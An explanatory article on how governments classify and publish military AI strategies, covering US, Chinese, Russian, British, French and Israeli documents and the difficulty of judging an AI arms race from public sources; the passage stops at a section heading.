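# Secret military AI strategies and the difficulty of judging an AI arms race from outside

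## Military doctrine, classification and open-source intelligence

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance images, steer drones, plan supply and suggest targets. Governments publish some of their plans for these systems and keep the rest secret. Most people who publicly debate an AI arms race have no security clearance, so they rely on the published part, and they reach different conclusions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that a narrative of a race with China has already taken hold in the United States, but they do not think China has so far been determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They are writing about general AI rather than weapons software, though public debate often treats the two as the same.

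### Doctrine, strategy and the system itself

A decision support system is software that sorts information and suggests options to commanders. Larkspur, a hypothetical but ordinary example, takes in drone video and radar returns, picks out what look like enemy guns, and gives a ranked list to an artillery commander, who decides what to fire at. Its owner could leave traces of it in several kinds of document, which are evidence of quite different things.

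Military strategy is a government's plan for building and using its forces to reach political ends. For example, a strategy might call for the army to offset a neighbour's larger artillery force by finding and hitting its guns faster, using AI to help find them. The strategy need not name the AI system.

Military doctrine is a force's authoritative teaching on how it will fight. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Publications* page describes it as what is "taught, believed, and advocated" as right, meaning what works best. For Larkspur, doctrine would cover matters such as how long a commander should spend checking a proposed target and who may overrule the list. Doctrine does not determine what an officer will do in a particular situation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* describes itself as authoritative but says it "requires judgement in its application",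 and it leaves the detail of policy and strategy to other documents.

Declaratory policy is what a state publicly says it would do. A defence minister who announces that a human will approve every strike Larkspur proposes is stating declaratory policy. The internal orders may match the announcement or make an exception for a massed missile attack, and nobody could tell which from the minister's wording.

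A ministry buys things through a procurement programme, which is a set of offices, budget lines and contracts. The programme often begins publicly with a request for proposal, a notice asking firms to bid, which shows only that the ministry wants the product. A contract award notice names the winning supplier, but Larkspur may still arrive late, in a reduced form, or not at all.

A fielded capability is one that units hold and can use, with trained crews and working data links. Two brigades using Larkspur in an exercise have a fielded capability, but a ministry with only a signed contract and a demonstration video does not. Doctrine can come before or after a fielded capability, since an army can publish doctrine for software that does not yet work, and a unit at war can use software for a year before anyone writes doctrine for it.

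### How classification works

A government classifies information by marking it as secret and limiting who may see it. In the United States, the rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives (ISOO, 2026) confirmed in March that the order still applies, including when officials want to put classified information into AI tools.

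Before an official may classify anything under the order, four conditions must hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have had it produced. The information must fall into a listed category, such as military plans and weapons systems, or the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems bearing on national security. And the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, in a way that he or she can identify or describe. The expected damage then sets the level:

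- Confidential: damage.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

The classification level therefore reflects the harm officials expect from disclosure, not a programme's size or sophistication. An army might openly admit that it uses AI to find guns, but classify Larkspur's detection range as Secret and the one camouflage pattern that reliably fools it as Top Secret. The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment, and directs them not to classify when there is significant doubt. If officials cannot set an earlier date, information stays classified for ten years by default, or for up to 25, with some exceptions beyond that. Ten years is a long time for software, and the version of Larkspur described in the declassified records would have been obsolete for most of that period.

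To read a classified file, a person needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", which is an official finding that they require that particular information for a government task. A submarine specialist with a clearance would therefore normally see nothing about Larkspur. Special access programmes add further restrictions, beyond those of the ordinary classification levels, for a specific class of information. Only a few senior officials can create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find both that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules would not protect it. The order also requires them to keep the number of such programmes to an absolute minimum and the number of people with access reasonably small, so many people with clearances cannot see the information in a given programme.

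The compilation rule matters most to people who work from public material. It allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that meets the standard for secrecy and that no single fact reveals. Suppose an army base advertises for radar technicians, its training calendar lists a new course in the spring, and a spare-parts order includes a certain kind of rugged computer. None of these facts is secret, but together they may show which brigade will get Larkspur and when.

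China's classification system looks similar to the American one. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) also has three levels, based on whether a leak would cause harm, serious harm or extremely serious harm. Later articles, which NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) reproduces in Chinese, limit access to each secret to the smallest group whose work requires it. They cap secrecy at 10, 20 or 30 years depending on the level, though officials can extend the term. They also require state bodies to protect data that become secret once gathered or linked.

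The American and Chinese rules differ in how much an outsider can learn about them. The categories in the American order are public. In China the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, decides what counts as a military secret, and the law requires the rules on scope to be published only "within the relevant range", which need not include the public. American agencies must mark which portions of a document are secret unless they have a waiver, while Chinese agencies may do so where conditions allow. Chinese officials must also protect "work secrets", which Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* describes as information that is not a state secret but could have some negative effect if released. The United States has a rough counterpart called controlled unclassified information.

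### Five degrees of openness

Governments do not simply publish or hide. They decide document by document, and the results fall into five degrees.

1. **The full text is public.** Anyone can read the Larkspur manual that the gunners read.
2. **A public summary stands in for a secret text.** The ministry writes a separate document for outsiders, who cannot check what the drafters left out or softened.
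3. **The text is public but has a classified annex**, a secret part of a document whose main text anyone can read. Readers have the real wording of the main text and know that something is missing, perhaps the list of target types that Larkspur may propose. The American order favours this form: where secrets make up a small portion of a document, officials must put them in a separate addendum whenever practicable.
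4. **The government acknowledges the document but withholds it.** Outsiders know that rules for Larkspur exist, and in some countries they can file a request for them and appeal when it fails.
5. **The government does not acknowledge the document.** An American agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when the fact of its existence is itself classified. A reader who gets that answer cannot tell a hidden document from no document.

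The list ranks documents by how accessible they are, which is not quite the same as how useful they are. A frank summary of a secret strategy can be more informative than a fully public text of generalities. A single system can also have documents at every level of access at once: a public budget line, a summarised strategy, and a set of rules that the ministry acknowledges but will not release.

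### What would make it an arms race

In an arms race, each rival builds up its arms largely in response to the other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes the usual mechanism, in which one state fields or demonstrates a new capability, its rivals feel pressure to match it, and the cycle of action and reaction can harden each side's view of the other as a threat. The pressure arises because military power is relative. According to Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a state's arms development promises to improve its power relative to an adversary, so the adversary must keep pace to maintain its position.

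A related idea is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. This can happen even if neither state is aggressive, because uncertainty about the other's intentions is enough. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) concedes that competition over AI may not amount to an arms race but argues that its dynamics still fit a security dilemma.

Suppose now that two years after Larkspur appears, the neighbouring state starts work on targeting software of its own. An analyst who wants to call this an arms race has to show three things:

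- what each side is building, as distinct from what it has announced or put out to tender;
- why each side is building it;
- that each side's effort responds to the other's.

An arms race requires two states to be responding to each other, which is easier to assume than to establish. Neighbouring states may make the same purchases at about the same time for other reasons. One may be short of recruits and want software to replace them. It may have drawn a lesson from another country's war, fear a third country, or have a domestic firm with something to sell. Even a state that does copy its rival is only catching up if the rival pays it no attention.

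*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that smaller wars speed the development and spread of military AI, and that this acceleration feeds arms racing between great powers, but it warns that the two steps "are not equally secure". Its evidence includes an estimate that China supplies 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. That is good evidence of who is equipping whom, but it does not show that China or the United States builds anything because the other does. Whether outsiders could ever show this from public material is disputed.

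### Why AI is harder to observe than missiles or ships

AI is harder to observe from outside than a warship, which takes years to build in a yard that satellites can photograph. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Four features of the technology account for most of the difficulty.

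Larkspur is software. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, points out that developers can conceal a training run and instantly copy a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights has, in effect, the model. A navy needs shipyards to build ten more frigates, while an army can copy Larkspur for ten more brigades as a file. The brigades would also need computers, radios and trained crews, and some of those are visible. The paper rates large-scale computing as partly observable.

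AI also has civilian uses. A model that detects vehicles in aerial video can help with traffic planning or with targeting, and the same data centre can train it for both. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that could help verify how their owners use them, considers the concern that nominally civilian computing might serve military purposes. It predicts that states will often trust their intelligence services to find the relevant military sites, but acknowledges that some high-risk military uses may not be tied to any easily detected site.

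A missile's range changes when engineers rebuild it, but an update might let Larkspur go overnight from recognising only howitzers to recognising mobile air defences, with no change to the vehicle that carries it. ISOO, writing about the handling of secrets, distinguishes systems that keep adapting while in use from systems that stay fixed until a developer modifies them. An outside observer would have trouble telling when either kind of system had changed.

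Finally, a system with AI can look exactly like one without it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar problem with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Their warheads differed, so experts built a detector that told them apart by their neutron emissions. According to the paper, no comparable physical measurement exists for AI that would reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. An inspector would have no such measurement to distinguish a command vehicle running Larkspur from one running a map program.

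*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists much the same obstacles but also reports Baker's argument that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware, especially chips.

### Open-source intelligence

Open-source intelligence is analysis built on lawfully accessible material, and is unrelated to open-source software. ODNI, the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, defines it in its *IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026* as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that addresses a specific intelligence need. Under this definition, a folder of press cuttings becomes intelligence when somebody uses it to answer a question.

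CSIS's *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right* traces American open-source intelligence to 1941, when the government founded a service to monitor foreign broadcasts, and describes a long period in which agencies used it largely for translated press and "grey literature". Cheap computing and commercial data have since greatly expanded the supply of open-source material.

Outside analysts of military AI rely mainly on published documents, press reports, imagery and commercial data. Official publications, such as strategies, budgets and testimony, show what a government is willing to state and what it has requested money for. Procurement notices show what a force wants and sometimes who will supply it. Military journals publish officers' arguments about how their side should fight, which may differ from how it will fight. Grey literature, such as theses, conference papers and technical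 reports issued outside commercial publishing, often gives more engineering detail than official sources. Patents, company filings and job advertisements link firms and people to projects. Press and broadcast reports add events and names, but reporters may repeat exaggerated claims. Commercial satellite images show buildings, power supply and vehicles, but not the software inside them. Battlefield photographs and video show equipment in use. Trade and shipping records, sold by private firms, help to trace chips and components.

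The compilation rule was written for cases where someone combines sources like these, but the Obama administration's order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A private researcher may therefore publish a conclusion about Larkspur that an official holding the same pieces would have to classify as Secret. Chinese law restricts public material more widely. It requires every organisation and citizen to guard state secrets. According to NPC Observer's text of the law, network operators must stop transmitting information they suspect of leaking secrets, report it, and delete it when the authorities require.

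## What governments publish about military AI and what they withhold

Since 2019 the American government has issued five major strategies and memoranda on military AI, and four of them have, or are due to have, an unpublished part. China does not appear to have published a military AI strategy, so outsiders study its white papers and its textbooks for officers. Russia's defence ministry releases very little. Most British defence policy on AI is public. The public learned of the best-known Israeli systems mainly from reporters.

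### The United States

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, completed its first AI strategy in 2018 and classified it. In February 2019 it released a short summary, which puts the strategy at the second degree of openness. The summary said that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI and that a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would spread the technology through the forces. Outsiders could not tell from the summary whether the full strategy ranked the two rivals, set dates or named weapons.

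According to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the department's Chief Digital and AI Officer replaced the secret 2018 strategy and a 2020 data strategy with a new strategy in November 2023. The new strategy is public. Among other things, it requires the department's components to review their policies on data aggregation and classification, the problem the compilation rule addresses. If officials gave the 2018 text the default ten-year term, it will stay secret until 2028, five years after it was replaced.

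National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024, had a long public text and a classified annex. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, gives the full title, which lists three aims: to advance American leadership in AI, to harness AI for national security, and to foster safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The White House also published a companion framework that prohibited agencies from using AI in certain ways, including to remove the human from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

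The next strategy came from the Department of War (2026) in a six-page memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. It commits the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force and names seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under a single leader:

- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite units with technology firms to find and test ways of fighting with and against AI.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain, the steps between finding a target and striking it.
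- **Ender's Foundry** speeds up simulation and feeds its results into development and operations.
- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours rather than years.
- **Project Grant** is to change deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results".
- **GenAI.mil** gives commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff, at all classification levels.
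- **Enterprise Agents** works out how to build and deploy AI agents for office work.

All seven descriptions are public, but some are much more useful to a reader than others. The entry for GenAI.mil includes a function and a number of users, which someone could later check. It is hard to tell from the entry for Project Grant whether the project consists of software, exercises or something else.

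Hegseth also required that users see a first demonstration of each project within six months, by early July 2026. Each military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own that would follow the same approach. Officials had 180 days to start writing "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not imposed by statute. Project leaders demonstrate their progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research, and the memorandum does not provide for a public version of these demonstrations.

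He calls military AI a race several times and once, in a passage about replaceable software components, writes of "the AI arms race". He names no rival, referring only to "adversaries" over whom the United States has a lead, and he instructs the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". This is good evidence of how the department's leadership wants its staff and suppliers to behave, but not of what another country is building or whether the seven projects respond to anything in particular. Such evidence may be in the Classified Annex, which the department sent "by separate cover", or it may not exist.

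In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to a June White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The fact sheet does not cover which models run there or what officers use them for. In the January memorandum, Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. If the department keeps to that, outsiders can guess roughly which generation of model it has and test the commercial version themselves, though not with the department's data and tools.

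### NSPM-11 and the missing directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden administration's NSM-25 "and associated guidance". In its fact sheet, the White House called NSM-25 outdated and blamed it for ideological mandates and a dangerous dependence on single vendors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by two of the council's fellows, describes the new memorandum as an order to speed up AI adoption that also revokes certain Biden-era restrictions.

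The public text of NSPM-11 has four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Under another provision, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including foreign governments' AI policies. American intelligence officers will therefore read the same kind of foreign public documents as civilian analysts, but will also have secret material to compare them with.

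Trump gave the government 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a classified annex and an updated Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive is the most open of the American documents. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012. The second, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and is marked "Cleared for public release". Its front page lists the office that drafted it, the official who approved it and the version it cancels. It sets policy and assigns responsibilities for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, and includes guidelines for making failures less likely and less harmful.

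Officials have been "largely unforthcoming" about how the department applies the directive and about specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). If Larkspur were a weapon that chose its own targets, an outsider could learn from the directive which kinds of senior official had to be involved, but not whether they had ever met to discuss it. Exceptions are equally hard to follow. A legislative provision catalogued by AGORA would require the secretary to tell the defence committees of Congress about any waiver of the directive within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The provision allows a classified annex, so the description might reach only the committees.

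A fully public text can also be unclear. People do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so two people can read the same Pentagon directive and disagree about whether it covers a given drone. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the department should update its definitions rather than replace them.

The update was still pending when Tan wrote, on 24 July. In June, the law firm Crowell & Moring had warned clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the revision could radically change the American approach. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons, and software that recommends targets, from causing friendly fire. He also doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks, and wanted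 answers by 26 June.

By early December, three months after the deadline, there seems to have been no public report of a new directive or of the annex. Officials could have issued the annex on time without mentioning it, so the lack of a report means little. The lack of news about the directive is more informative, since the department released both earlier versions. The new directive may be late, finished but not yet released, or deliberately restricted this time, and an outsider has no good way to tell which.

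### American documents that reached the public through reporters

Some American plans become public without any official decision to release them. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced that he wanted an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts, and a team called Project Agincourt to prepare it. The team's two leaders set out its timetable in a one-page memorandum on 30 November. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) published the memorandum's main contents two days later, after a reporter obtained it.

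The team was to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December, and put forward a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach an initial working state by 1 October 2027. Creating a new combatant command needs legislation, but the two leaders wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The schedule and fallback on the internal page are more useful for judging how fast the department means to move than the ambition in Hegseth's public speech.

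The five degrees of openness describe what a government does with a document, so a leak does not change the document's degree. A leak shows outsiders only part of a record whose full size they don't know, and usually a part that someone had a reason to pass on.

Leaks also lose detail when other outlets retell them. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) ("The Pentagon Will Entrust AI with Choosing Strike Targets in Future Wars") reports that Bloomberg examined internal documents on a revised American targeting doctrine. Life.ru is a Russian news site with funding from Russia's digital ministry, and its headline is stronger than its own summary, which says that AI will get "a more important role" in the process. Readers who saw only this version would know that a revised doctrine probably exists, but should be cautious about believing anything more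 specific.

### China

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects war to move from a mechanized stage to an informatized one, built on networks and data, and then to an "intelligentized" one, centered on AI and autonomy. The public evidence of how it plans to make these changes comes from texts, some far more authoritative than others.

China's State Council Information Office published the country's most recent defence white paper in July 2019. In it, the government says that military use of AI is accelerating, along with that of quantum information, big data and cloud computing, and that intelligentized warfare is on the horizon. The government also admits that the PLA had not finished mechanizing and urgently needed to improve its use of information technology. The paper is fully public and has high political authority, but it is declaratory policy written partly for foreign readers,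 and it omits AI programmes, spending on them, and any rules for their use. Morris (2026) writes in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that the paper is about seven years old and still has no successor.

A later white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, treats military AI as a subject for international rules, alongside outer space and cyberspace. It continues the approach of a 2021 position paper to a United Nations conference, in which China urged major powers to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Neither paper is about what the PLA is building.

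Governments can easily publish diplomatic statements of this kind and easily withdraw from them. At an international summit on responsible military AI in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration, and both China and the United States declined, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report for the UN's disarmament research institute. An American-led declaration of 2023 had called for military AI to be "transparent to and auditable by" the relevant defence personnel, which limited that transparency to the state's own staff.

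On 13 November 2020, China's Central Military Commission issued trial guidelines on joint operations, which combine the army, navy, air force and other services. The stated reason was to take account of modern warfare, including the faster development of "precision, intelligence, stealth, and unmanned weaponry". The guidelines would probably reveal more than any other text about how China means to fight, but the PLA has acknowledged them and has not released the full text, which puts them at the fourth degree. Readers can conclude from the announcement that the commission thought AI and unmanned weapons important enough to change its operational guidance, but whether the guidelines assign AI any particular task is unknown.

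Analysts use textbooks instead. *Science of Military Strategy* is the standard work on Chinese military thinking at the highest level, covering war, deterrence and the development of forces. Active-duty theorists write it, officers study it in military schools, and operational commanders consult it. The Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University have produced six editions between them over four decades, and an edition's authority depends partly on which institution produced it. Morris considers the academy's 2013 edition the most authoritative available because of its detail and its authors, but it appeared before AI became central to the PLA's public description of future war.

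The university's 2020 edition is newer and adds sections on China's security environment and new technologies. Morris finds that it mostly repeats earlier thinking, and it predates the recent wars from which the PLA would have learned most about drones and AI. Readers therefore have to choose between the weightier edition and the one with more recent material on technology. PLA participants told Morris at an unofficial dialogue that neither institution had a new edition coming.

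Campaigns are the level below strategy, where commanders plan an island landing or a blockade. The main text is *Science of Campaigns*, edited by Zhang Yuliang, one of the PLA's leading operational theorists, and published by the National Defense University in 2006. It covers joint firepower strikes, landings, blockades and the planning behind them. It is almost no help on questions about AI, because it predates both the PLA's adoption of intelligentized warfare and the 2016 reforms that reorganised the forces into joint theatre commands. A command that plans a blockade today has a different structure from any in the book, and may have software that nobody foresaw when it was written.

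More specialised works fill part of the gap. *Science of Joint Operations* and *Science of Informationized Warfare* cover their subjects across the services, and *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, from 2004, covers the missile force that the PLA later renamed the Rocket Force. Several show the PLA's ideas moving towards intelligentized warfare. Military encyclopedias and dictionaries define terms and help foreign readers match Chinese concepts to Western ones. Most of these books date from the mid-1990s and early 2000s, and they describe operations in broad, abstract terms.

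Journals and newspapers are more current, although access to some of them is now more limited. *China Military Science* and *Military Art*, both from the Academy of Military Sciences, are probably the most authoritative journals. *PLA Daily*, the military's main newspaper, reports on training and strategy every day. As with military journals elsewhere, an article may express only its author's opinion. Morris calls even the doctrinal textbooks "guideposts, not predictors", and analysts disagree about how far to rely on any of this writing.

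Chinese firms and research teams publicise hardware more readily than the PLA publishes plans. Grantland and colleagues list a combat vehicle running on a DeepSeek AI model, which the state-owned firm Norinco unveiled in early 2025, and a military-funded team's announcement that its software had designed warship electrical systems with 100 percent accuracy. Norinco had a product to sell and the team had funding to justify, so both had reason to promote their work. According to a Brookings Institution paper quoted in the same report, outsiders cannot assess with high confidence how mature such capabilities are or whether the more autonomous weapons have been deployed.

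### Russia

Russia has a public national AI strategy, which President Putin adopted by decree in 2019 and revised in 2024. It is largely a civilian document about research, data, skills and industry, and does not cover the armed forces' plans.

Russia's defence ministry has released scattered information about its work on military AI. After a conference with the Russian Academy of Sciences in March 2018, it posted a list of ten proposals, which included an AI laboratory, war games and the monitoring of foreign research. The list did not show which proposals were funded. In August 2022, officials said that the ministry had set up a department to develop AI for weapons. The announcement did not give the department's size, budget or projects.

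In 2023 Russian diplomats submitted a paper to the UN group that discusses autonomous weapons, setting out the ministry's concept for developing and using weapons with AI. The paper is the closest thing to a published Russian military AI policy. It mainly states principles, such as human responsibility and compliance with international law, and does not describe programmes. Because it was written for diplomats, outsiders cannot be sure whether it is the ministry's working text or a version prepared for the UN group, so they cannot be sure whether it belongs at the first or second degree of openness.

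Spending decisions are much less open. Russia classifies its state armament programme, the long-term plan for buying weapons, and the public hears about it when officials choose to mention it. A remark that the next programme will favour AI shows what the speaker wants to stress, but not what share of the money will go to AI.

The war in Ukraine has revealed more about Russia's military AI than the defence ministry has. Grantland and colleagues describe three Russian tools used against Ukraine: Glaz, which extracts coordinates from drone video; Groza, which calculates range and firing data; and ZOV Maps, which helps units see their position and surroundings. They also report that by 2025 Russia had begun collecting battlefield data on a large scale, including video, telemetry, strike results and the performance of individual operators, and that Russian officials have admitted to being one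 and a half to two years behind Ukraine. This second-hand account shows that Russia has developed task-specific software around its drones and guns, but not whether it did so under a plan made in Moscow or through improvisations that the ministry adopted later.

### Britain and France

Britain publishes more of the policy that falls between high-level principles and equipment. The Ministry of Defence released its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy in June 2022 with a policy statement on safe and responsible use. In the statement, the ministry allows for AI in weapons but rules out any that would identify, select and attack targets without appropriate human involvement.

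In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a joint service publication on dependable AI that instructs the ministry's own staff. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and sets rules for assessing a project's risk and deciding who must approve it. JSP 936 is more informative than a strategy, which describes what a ministry hopes for, because it sets out what a British official has to do before Larkspur could enter service, and a member of Parliament can ask whether the official did it.

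A House of Lords committee took evidence on AI in weapons during 2023 and published its findings, and the government had to reply. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 then announced a "digital targeting web", intended to link sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027, and more than a billion pounds for it and related work.

The British government publishes more about its rules for military AI than about what its systems can do. The Ministry of Defence does not normally publish how accurate a targeting system is, which enemy methods defeat it, or exactly which units have it. Anyone can ask for this information under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act has exemptions for defence and national security, and officials may in some cases refuse to confirm or deny that they hold it.

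France also emphasises public plans, but gives more detail on firms and money. Grantland and colleagues trace its policy to a public task-force report of 2019, which warned that forces without AI would lose operational advantage. The government created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024 and has announced plans to invest two billion euros in defence AI by 2030. Airbus has a 50-million-euro contract to put AI into the forces' weapons, information and cybersecurity systems, and Mistral AI has an agreement to supply models and software under AMIAD's oversight. According to the student report, France creates a risk by not clearly specifying its standards for testing, auditing and oversight, which is roughly the part that Britain published.

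### Israel

In Israel, by contrast, the public had names and descriptions of working systems before it had any detailed official account of the rules for using them.

Israeli army officers spoke to the press about AI after the fighting in Gaza in 2021, and early in the war that began in October 2023 the army's website briefly mentioned the Gospel, a system that helps to produce targets quickly. Most people, however, know about these systems from the reporting of the journalist Yuval Abraham. In November 2023 he described the Gospel at length in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* as software that proposes buildings and other structures for attack. In April 2024 he reported on Lavender, which according to his sources rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

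Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the staff checking its output often spent only seconds on each name. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said that its analysts had to verify each target independently.

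The army's reply confirmed that something called Lavender existed. But the army did not release the orders, technical descriptions or records of use that would show which of the two accounts of the software was correct. Six insiders describing the same practice is substantial evidence, though they were anonymous and each could describe only the part of the work they had seen.

The length of a state's publications is a misleading measure of its military AI. By 2023, Britain had published far more official policy on the subject than Israel, but Israel, unlike Britain, was using AI software to produce targets on a large scale.

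### What a public text reveals about its hidden part

Public documents often refer to their secret parts, but some reveal more than others. The public text of NSM-25 stated that its annex covered further sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. NSPM-11 is less specific, referring only to "sensitive national security issues", a phrase that could describe the contents of almost any classified document.

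The Department of War's January 2026 memorandum reveals more than either. Hegseth orders the department to accelerate "special initiatives outlined in classified annexes", including those in the annex sent separately. The wording shows that there is more than one annex and that they contain projects as well as principles. The Chief Digital and AI Officer must track these projects together with the less secret ones, rank them by speed and impact, and report on them monthly to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research.

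If Larkspur were in the annex, a careful reader could work out who supervised it, how often they heard about it and what they would reward, but not that it existed. Nor could the reader learn how many secret projects there are, what they cost or which countries they concern.

Gaps in the public part of the strategy don't reliably show what the hidden part contains. None of the seven named projects is plainly about cyber attack or nuclear command, for example. Such work may be in the annex, but the department might instead run it under another strategy or have decided against it.

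The dates and responsible offices are more certain. The January annex existed, at least in draft, by the time Hegseth signed the memorandum. The annex to NSPM-11 had not been issued when Trump signed the public text, so the policy was still incomplete. NSPM-11 makes the Secretary of War responsible for the new weapons directive but names no author for the annex, so readers cannot tell from the public text who was responsible for any delay.

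NSPM-11 also suggests which later documents the public may see. A joint strategy on AI risk was due within 120 days, by 3 October, for review "prior to publication". Methods for testing AI systems had the same deadline, but officials are to write them "at appropriate classification levels" and publish them only "where appropriate". If neither document appears, outsiders have more reason to ask what happened to the strategy than to the testing methods.

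Deadlines are a modest test of whether a plan is progressing. LawAI, a legal research institute, says a new Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The timetable that Vincent obtained sets 7 January as the due date for a nomination to lead a new command, which is hard to hide. Meeting a deadline shows only that somebody delivered a report or a name, and a programme can miss one without having failed.

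The table rates each document by the openness of its text, which may differ from the openness of the systems it covers.

| State and document | Date | Degree of openness | What outsiders lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Defense Department AI strategy | 2018, summary 2019 | 2: public summary | The full strategy |
| US: Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | 1: full text | How officials apply it; the update ordered in 2026 |
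| US: data and AI adoption strategy | November 2023 | 1: full text | Details of particular systems |
| US: NSM-25 (rescinded) | October 2024 | 3: classified annex | The annex |
| US: AI strategy memorandum | January 2026 | 3: classified annex | The secret projects and progress reports |
| US: NSPM-11 | June 2026 | 3: classified annex promised | The annex, and whether it exists yet |
| China: defence white paper | July 2019 | 1: full text | AI programmes, spending and rules |
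| China: arms control white paper | November 2025 | 1: full text | The PLA's own AI plans |
| China: joint operations guidelines (trial) | November 2020 | 4: acknowledged, withheld | The full text |
| China: *Science of Military Strategy* | 2013 and 2020 | 1: full text | Thinking since 2020 |
| China: *Science of Campaigns* | 2006 | 1: full text | AI, and the present command structure |
| Russia: concept for weapons with AI | Submitted 2023 | 1 or 2: unclear | Programmes, and any fuller internal version |
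| Russia: state armament programme | Renewed periodically | 4: acknowledged, withheld | The plan and its spending on AI |
| Britain: Defence AI Strategy and JSP 936 | 2022 and 2024 | 1: full text | Performance and deployment of systems |
| Israel: records and orders for Lavender | Reported 2024 | 4 or 5: system acknowledged, papers withheld | The rules and records of use |

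## The view that military AI plans should stay secret

Officials who move an AI project into a classified annex may well accept that the public has an interest in it, but they worry that rivals can read whatever the public reads and do more with it. An enemy who learns how Larkspur recognises a gun could design a net that hides real guns, or build plywood decoys that it would rank first. An enemy with access to its training data could corrupt them. A rival that steals the model can run it, and one that learns only which method worked can skip the methods that failed.

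Software adds to the danger because every copy of Larkspur has the same blind spot, so a trick that fools one brigade's copy fools all of them until somebody retrains the model. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) want much more outside testing of the AI that governments use in diplomacy and war, but they accept that states have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data, models and test standards involved. They also warn that ministries and allies that use the same vendor may experience the same failures.

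Keeping every capability secret would be a poor rule even for military purposes, however, because a weapon can't deter adversaries who don't know it exists. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have tried to work out when a state gains by revealing a capability and when it gains by hiding it.

### When to show a weapon and when to hide it

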